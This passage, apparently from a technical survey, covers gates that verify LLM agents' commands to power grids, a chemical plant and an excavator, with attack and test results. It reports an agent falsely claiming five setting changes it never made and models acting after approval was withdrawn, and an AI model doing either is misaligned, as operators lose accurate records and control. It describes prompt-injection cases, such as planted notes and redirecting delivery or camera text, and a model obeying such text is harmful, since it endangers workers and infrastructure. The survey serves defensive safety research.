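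Xia's remedy is to read four smart meters whose data travel by another route. The gate adds the predicted rise to each meter's reading and compares the sum with the limit. Suppose the true voltage is 1.040, the falsified estimate is 1.032, and the extra export would add 0.014. The gate would predict 1.046 and approve the command if it relied on the estimate, but it predicts 1.054 from the meter reading and refuses. If the readings are far enough below the limit, the gate also tries a quarter or half of the change first and compares the result with its prediction.

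| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% margin | 22% | 100% |
| Simulation, meter readings and trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

The refusal rates are high because Xia deliberately placed every safe request within 1% of the limit. Further from the limit, the meter check almost never refuses. The improved gate approved 20% of unsafe requests when attackers tailored their false data to it, even after Xia fixed a weakness that such attacks had revealed.

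When Xia fed the same four readings into the software that estimates the grid's state, the software weighed them against the false reports, and the gate approved 32% of unsafe requests. Comparing the readings directly with the limit reduced this to 8%, with a similar rate of false refusals.

Utility records can be wrong without any attack. Grids carry power on three phases, which are separate sets of wires, and utilities sometimes record a customer on the wrong one. With such an error, the ordinary simulation gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the improved gate approved 12%. The meters helped less here because each meter's phase is taken from the same faulty records.

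Xia also replaced the scripted requests with three current Claude models. Without any gate, the models usually compared the estimate with the meters without being told to, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under false data caused a violation. A planted note saying that verification was unnecessary led Haiku 5.5 to approve two unsafe requests and Sonnet 5.5 to approve one. The gate blocked all three. Current models are far more careful than Rafy's random source, but a planted note can still stop them from checking.

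### What happens after a refusal

TwinGridShield fails closed, so a command reaches the equipment only if it passes every check. When the gate refuses a command, it lists the limits the command would break and refers the decision to a human operator or a separately certified controller. In the three-bus example, the operator would learn that the command would overload the lines through bus 2.

A gate also has to block the command when it cannot finish its calculation. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an LLM assistant for a simulation of the Greek transmission grid. Their software never treats a missing measurement as zero, and it reports a simulation that finds no solution as "unavailable". Otherwise, a failed calculation could look like a grid with no violations.

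Doing nothing is safe only if the grid is already in a safe state. Suppose a storm has taken out the direct line in the three-bus grid, and 90 MW is flowing through lines rated at 70 MW. The assistant proposes disconnecting 10 MW of load. This would help, but the lines would still carry 80 MW, so the predicted state is outside S and the gate rejects the command. If the load budget doesn't allow a cut of at least 20 MW, no single load cut can pass, and the outcome depends on how quickly a person responds.

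Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) use a different rule for a simulated chemical plant in *OperAItor*. Their simulation gate gives priority to plans that restore normal operation. If it finds none, it can release the best plan that improves on doing nothing. A grid gate could use the same rule, but only when the grid already breaks a limit, because there is no reason to accept a command that moves a safe grid into an unsafe state.

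Their tests show the cost of inaction. With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. They then let LLM agents respond, with different checks on the agents' commands. The two models in the table worked under different decision schedules, so the columns are not comparable with each other:

| Check on the agent's commands | Plant stops, GPT-5 nano | Plant stops, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
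| None beyond a valid format | 9 | 13 |
| Second call to the same LLM | 11 | 15 |
| Simulation over 30 minutes | 5 | 12 |
| Written rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 7 |
| Written rules and simulation | 6 | 9 |

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, and no check was consistently the best. With Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, the plant stopped seven or eight times whichever check they used.

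One case shows why a plant needs to check a command's consequences. A drum was leaking, and an unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, when it would have run for 46 if the agent had done nothing. The simulation gate chose a plan that kept the plant running until the leak ended. But the simulator was an exact copy of the plant, and the plant was paused during each decision. With GPT-5 nano, decisions with a simulated check took two or three minutes, which might be too long during a real fault.

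In four scenarios where the plant lost cooling, an analysis found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. Escalating to a person is right in those cases, but the person needs time to act. CISA and its partner agencies warn that false alarms from AI systems distract operators, and that operators who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. A gate that escalates every refusal could distract operators in the same way. The chemical plant's gate returns the reason for a refusal to the agent and allows up to four proposals per decision, so fewer cases reach a person.

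The operator who takes over also needs to know which commands reached the equipment. TwinGridShield keeps a log in which each entry includes a digest, or short fingerprint, of the one before, so changing an old entry invalidates all later ones. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for such a log. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an LLM agent that controlled real industrial equipment through a safety layer. In one run, the agent reported five changes to the settings over more than three hours in which it had issued no commands.

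### Safe commands that nobody wanted

Rafy acknowledges that the gate cannot check whether an operator's objective is legitimate. If the lines in the three-bus grid can carry 100 MW, the gate will release a command to open the direct line whether the work order is hostile or comes from a maintenance crew. It will also release a command that cuts off some customers for no reason, as long as the cut stays within the budget.

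Opening the line causes harm that the limits do not cover. Before the command, the grid could lose any one line and still supply bus 3, but afterwards losing either remaining line blacks out bus 3. Grid operators call the ability to survive the loss of any one component N-1 security. A gate could test for it by simulating each further failure, but Rafy's safe set does not include this condition. Even then, the gate would accept an unwanted command whenever the grid had enough spare capacity.

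Only someone with authority, not a simulation, can say whether the command is wanted. Mylonas and colleagues require the operator to approve certain actions, and each approval is valid once, for one user, session, tool and set of values. In 1,416 test runs with four LLMs, none of these actions ran without approval. When the researchers removed the layer that enforces this, the same model carried out the action in all 45 runs that should have needed approval. The actions only started simulations and forecasts, so a mistaken approval would have done little harm. For a switching command, the operator should see the predicted result along with the request, because a person cannot work out the power flows unaided.

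### Harm from several commands

Each of Rafy's trials checks one command against one snapshot of the grid. Suppose the gate allows any command that disconnects up to 20% of the current load. Four successive cuts, each removing 15% of the load at that time, would all pass, but together they would remove 48% of the original load. Like the water tank's volume budget, the load budget has to include earlier commands.

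The household robot that boxed the medicine and later threw the box away posed the same problem, which *SafetyDrift* (2026) calls safety drift. The safety layer in *Narrow and Deep* guards against it by limiting both the size of each change and the total change. It refused nine commands for exceeding the limit on total change and one for exceeding the limit on a single change, so checking only single changes would have missed most of these commands.

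The gate can also fail when two commands arrive at once. In the three-bus grid with ratings of 100 MW, opening either the direct line or the line between buses 1 and 2 is safe, but opening both cuts off bus 3. If two assistants submit these commands at the same moment and the gate checks both against the same snapshot, it releases both. The gate therefore has to handle one command at a time and update its snapshot of the grid before checking the next.

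The order of commands also matters. If the lines are rated at 70 MW, opening the direct line becomes safe once the load at bus 3 has fallen by 20 MW. *Network Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), which plans sequences of switching operations, notes that a layout can be feasible by itself but unreachable within a sequence. Its method checks the whole sequence with an AC power flow and, if the sequence fails, prevents the planner from reusing the same consecutive steps.

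### Voltage, oscillations and slow damage

A DC power flow leaves out voltage and reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage without delivering useful energy. It also calculates only the steady state after a command, so it cannot show swings before the grid settles or a chain of equipment shutdowns.

An expert investigation published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators, found that the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 had a combination of causes, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and generators disconnecting one after another as the voltage rose. AI played no part in the blackout, but TwinGridShield has no limits covering any of these causes, so it could approve a command that contributed to a similar event.

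An AC power flow would add voltage and reactive power, but it still calculates a steady state. Studying oscillations requires simulating the grid over time, which takes longer and needs more data about the generators. Such a simulation also covers only a limited period. In one of the chemical plant's scenarios, the unchecked agent and the agent checked by a second LLM call both made repeated adjustments that led to a shutdown about four hours into the run. The plan that the simulation gate chose kept the plant running in that case, but a 30-minute forecast could miss damage that builds up so slowly.

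## An excavator whose approval is tied to one exact motion

The power-grid gate releases a command as soon as the check is done, and opening a line takes only a moment. An excavator is slower, and in one set of simulations a full bucket needs more than 11 seconds to reach the dump site before any soil falls. A motion that a gate correctly approved can be wrong by the time the bucket opens, because the operator may have closed the site, someone may have substituted another motion, or the machine may have shifted.

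In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) present a gate that ties each approval to one exact motion, repeats the checks when the motion starts and keeps checking while the machine moves. They call this execution-bound authorisation.

### Approvals that go out of date

Programmers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use". A program checks something that then changes before the program acts on the result. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-367*, a program confirms that a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. An attacker who swaps in a different file between the two steps can make the program write to a file the user has no right to change.

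MITRE recommends locking the resource before checking it, so that nothing can change between the check and the action. Where locking is impossible, shortening the time between the two makes an attack harder, and a second check afterwards shows whether the action went as intended. The second check is of little use with an excavator, because the machine has already dumped the soil by then.

AI agents already have this problem. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes 17 flaws, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments that the user could not see. In the other five, the approval still applied after something had changed, as when someone rewrote a script after the user had approved it.

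Santos-Grueiro also gave five models tasks in which, partway through, the owner withdrew approval or changed something the approval depended on. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed the task without authority in 30 of 36 runs when it was not notified of the change, and in none when it was. A careful model therefore helps only if it is told of the change in time, and it can do nothing about a motion it has already sent to an excavator.

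Approvals can also become wrong without an attacker or a change of mind. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were correct when given were wrong eight control steps later. An LLM reviewer that takes two seconds to answer is eight steps late in a system that acts four times a second.

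Their remedy gives each approval a lifetime, which is the distance to the limit divided by the recent rate of change. If a tank's level is 10 cm below its limit and has been changing by 2 cm a step, an approval lasts five steps. This cut the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%, although a sudden change can still reach the limit sooner than estimated. Agents that work with files and web services are harder to protect. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) combined three defences, including monitoring for changes, but reduced the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%.

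### From a work order to a motion

In the excavator design, the LLM proposes what to do, but ordinary software produces the motion:

1. The operator issues a mission contract, which lists the permitted skills, the permitted destinations and numeric limits. Each contract has a version number.
2. The operator also issues a permission that expires, much like the capability tokens of the Device Context Protocol. It can never allow more than the contract, and the operator can withdraw it at any time.
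3. The LLM proposes an action by naming a skill, a destination, a target and a speed.
4. A program called the generator turns the action into an exact motion, which gives the angles of the swing, boom, arm and bucket at every moment.
5. Other software checks the motion against the limits of the joints, the hydraulic cylinders and the oil flow. The gate checks the action against the contract and the permission.

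An LLM that reads site documents may encounter hostile text in one of them. Suppose a delivery note names a different dump site, and the model copies it into the destination field. The gate rejects the proposal because of the value's provenance, meaning where it came from.

Each protected field needs an authentication code, which software calculates from a secret key, the field's exact value and the type of source. The gate accepts a skill, destination, coordinate frame or unit only if its code shows that it came from a trusted command. Observations may fill only the numeric fields that the contract allows. The LLM does not have the key, so it cannot pass off a sentence from the delivery note as an instruction from the operator.

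Like CaMeL's tags, the authentication codes do not depend on recognising hostile text, so the gate would refuse an honest note too. A false observation can still do harm within the numeric limits, for example by making the excavator dig too deep.

### A lease for one motion

If the proposal passes, the gate issues a lease, a signed record that permits one motion once. The lease contains digests of the action, the contract, the generated motion and the machine's state at the time of approval. It also contains the permission, an expiry time and how far the joints may drift before the motion starts. Changing the motion by even a fraction of a degree would change its digest.

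When a request arrives to start the motion, the gate does the following:

1. It confirms that the lease is genuine, has not expired and is unused.
2. It compares the digests of the requested action, the motion, the recorded state and the current contract with those in the lease.
3. It checks the action again against the current contract and permission.
4. It measures the joints and confirms that they are close enough to the motion's starting position.
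5. It marks the lease as used and sends the motion to the controller.

The gate holds a lock throughout these steps, as MITRE advises. If the operator closes the site during them, the closure takes effect after step 5, and the software supervising the motion must handle it.

Marking a lease as used prevents an attacker from sending the same request twice, but one decision by the operator could still produce two leases if the first request times out and the software asks again. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), which concerns LLM agents in general, proposes a durable record that allows each confirmation to create only one authorisation. A retry has to reuse the original confirmation.

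Step 4 needs a tolerance because a heavy arm never holds perfectly still. In the simulations, the joints drifted by up to 0.0033 radians, or about 0.2°, while the machine held a full bucket for about a second. Demanding exactly the same position would have blocked all 52 delayed starts. The design calculates the tolerance for each motion:

```
tolerance = smallest margin − (fastest joint speed × time between samples) / 2
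```

The smallest margin is the closest the motion brings any joint or cylinder to the end of its travel, expressed as an angle. The second term allows for movement between the samples at which the software checked the motion. If the smallest margin is 0.12 radians and a joint can move 0.02 radians between samples, the tolerance is 0.11 radians. The actual tolerances were 0.096 to 0.115 radians, or roughly 6°.

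This tolerance keeps the joints away from their limits but does little to control where the soil lands. At 8 metres from the swing axis, 0.1 radians of swing is 80 cm of movement, so the operator needs to leave about that much margin inside the edge of the dump site.

### 672 requests to the gate

Heydari Shahna and colleagues first tested the gate without moving an excavator. They sent 552 attacks and 120 legitimate requests to 14 versions of the gate and counted how many unauthorised motions each version released:

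| Checks | Unauthorised motions released |
|---|---|
| None | 504 |
| Physical limits only | 504 |
| Schema and mission limits | 240 |
| Schema, mission limits and physical limits | 240 |
| Full checks at approval, but only the lease's authenticity, expiry and single use at the start | 120 |
| Full design | 0 |

The other 48 attacks could not produce an unauthorised motion under any version. Half specified a dangerous but authorised target, and the rest tried to write directly to the machine's actuators, which the test setup prevented. Physical checks alone stopped none of the attacks that could succeed, because all of those motions were mechanically sound.

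The fifth row shows the failures that result from trusting an old approval. All 120 involved a change after the approval, such as a withdrawn permission, a substituted target or a different machine state.

The full design accepted all 120 legitimate requests. A version that required the machine's state to match exactly also stopped every attack, but it refused 24 legitimate requests because the bucket had drifted by 4 mm, which was within the 10 mm the test allowed.

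Removing one component at a time showed that the others did not compensate for its absence. Without the provenance codes, 48 attacks succeeded, and without the link between lease and motion, another 48 did. An automated attacker that adapted to the gate's replies failed in all 5,120 queries against the full design, but got past nearly all the other versions.

As with the power-grid gate, the zero result shows only that the software enforces its rules, here against attacks the researchers wrote themselves.

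They also gave hostile text to two small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Without a gate, 29 or 30 of every 30 attacked prompts led to an unauthorised command. Schema, mission and physical checks stopped all of these commands. The lease added nothing, because it helps when something changes after approval, and the text had misled the models before then.

### Closing the site while the bucket moves

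The loaded tests used a physics simulation of a 30-tonne excavator carrying 1.0 to 1.7 tonnes of soil. The simulation tracked where the soil landed, so the researchers could measure the outcome independently of the gate's decisions. Scripts supplied the proposals so that every gate received the same ones.

In one test, the operator closed the site half a second after the approval and about half a second before the motion started. The versions without a full recheck dumped the whole load at the closed site. The full design kept the soil in the bucket and dumped it after the site reopened.

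In another case, someone submitted a motion toward a second dump site, using the approval for the first. The contract permitted both sites, so the simpler gates let the motion through. The full design refused it because the motion's digest did not match the lease.

While the excavator moves, supervising software checks every 10 milliseconds that the permission and contract still hold and that the joints are within the tolerance of the planned motion. If any check fails, it cancels the motion and requests a planned stop. This catches changes that a recheck at the start would miss, such as the operator closing the site while the bucket is swinging.

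Each joint's stop follows a polynomial with six coefficients, just enough to match the joint's planned position, speed and acceleration at the switch and to bring it to rest at a chosen position with zero acceleration. The software tries durations from 0.5 to 8 seconds and takes the shortest that passes its checks. It also chooses an end position that curls the bucket back to keep the soil inside.

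If a joint is moving at a steady speed *v* when a smooth stop of *T* seconds begins, it travels a further *vT*/2, not counting the bucket's extra curl. An excavator swinging at 17° a second would turn another 17° during a two-second stop. In the simulations, the longest stop covered 33°.

Heydari Shahna and colleagues closed the site at ten different moments in each of four digging situations and compared four responses. The soil columns show the largest amount that landed in the closed site. The last three columns cover closures while the loaded bucket was still swinging:

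| Response | Soil, closure before dumping | Soil, closure during dumping | Time to settle | Swing back | Peak swing torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the motion | 1.23 m³ | 1.23 m³ | – | – | – |
| Freeze in place | 0 | 0.24 m³ | 6.3 s | 24.9° | 102% of the limit |
| Planned stop without the curl | – | 0.51 m³ | – | – | – |
| Planned stop with the curl | 0 | 0.33 m³ | 2.1 s | 0.05° | 74% of the limit |

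The planned stop cut the largest spill from 1.23 to 0.33 cubic metres. Some of the soil that still spilled was already in the air when the operator closed the site, so no stop could have prevented that part of the spill.

Freezing the machine spilled less but strained the swing drive. The controller commanded the arm to hold its position at once, which a loaded arm cannot do. The drive ran at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds while the arm overshot and swung back by as much as 24.9°, which is dangerous for anyone standing beside the machine.

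These strain figures do not cover closures during dumping. If the arm has stopped swinging by then, freezing it might do little harm and save more soil. A design could use the planned stop while the bucket swings and a freeze once it starts to empty, but the researchers did not test that combination.

Machine builders already distinguish kinds of stop. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, and the robot may leave its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can. A category 1 stop brings the robot to rest under control and then cuts the power, while category 2 leaves the power on. The excavator's planned stop most resembles category 2, because the controller has to keep holding the loaded bucket. The planned stop suits a change of permission, but the machine still needs an emergency stop for a person in its path, who may be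 within the 33° that the planned stop needs.

The excavator cannot resume the old motion when the site reopens. The generator plans a new motion from rest, and the gate checks it and issues a new lease. This worked in all 96 runs that the software had interrupted.

*NavGPT-3* (2026), a system for robot navigation, solves the same problem by giving the permission to move a version number. The number goes up whenever the system withdraws or replaces the permission, and the robot ignores any command with an old number, so a command queued before a pause cannot restart the robot.

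### What the simulations leave out

No real excavator has run this design. The simulation paused the machine while the software calculated each stop, which typically took 142 milliseconds. A real machine swinging at 17° a second would turn another 2.4° before it began to stop, and a bucket that was already tipping would keep losing soil.

The pause hides a second problem. The stop starts from the machine's planned position when the software noticed the closure, but 142 milliseconds later the machine would be somewhere else. The software would have to plan from a predicted position or keep a stop ready at all times, and either approach would need testing. The researchers guarantee detection within 10 milliseconds if the supervising software runs on time. They do not guarantee that it will always find an acceptable stop, although it did in every test.

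The guarantees also assume that the operator, the motion generator, the sensors, the clock and the gate are trustworthy, and that nothing else can send commands to the hydraulics. They cover an attacker who controls everything the LLM reads and proposes, and who can alter or repeat requests. But an attacker who took over the motion generator could produce a harmful motion for the gate to approve.

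The position check compares joint angles, so it can't detect whether the excavator's base has moved. If the machine slid a metre on wet ground after the approval, its joint angles would still match, but the bucket would empty in the wrong place.

The supervising software checks for withdrawn permission and unexpected joint movement, but not for people. A worker who walks into the dump site is safe only if the operator notices and closes the site, or if another system stops the machine. *NavGPT-3* includes such a system, in which an obstacle or a late control signal triggers a protective stop without waiting for the model. The stop stays in force until it is explicitly cleared.

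### AuthGuard-R

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots in general. The operator signs a mission that names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, and an expiry time. One gate compares each proposed action with this mission, and a separate gate checks physical safety. Suppose a hospital robot is taking medicine to Station 101 and its camera picks up a notice redirecting deliveries to Station 103. The trip to 103 may be safe, but text from a camera cannot change the signed destination. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator signs a new mission.

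Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 attacks, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 proposals. It checks named actions such as "go to Station 101", not the exact motion. It approves or rejects each action before the action starts and does not supervise the movement. Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet connected it to a simulator or a robot.

In one early trial, the robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission did not include that condition. A hostile instruction led the model to send the robot back, and the gate accepted the action because the mission allowed it. After the researchers added the missing rule, the gate rejected the same action. The excavator would have the same problem if its operator marked the dump site too large in the contract, because the gate would issue a valid lease for a dump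 beyond the site's real edge.
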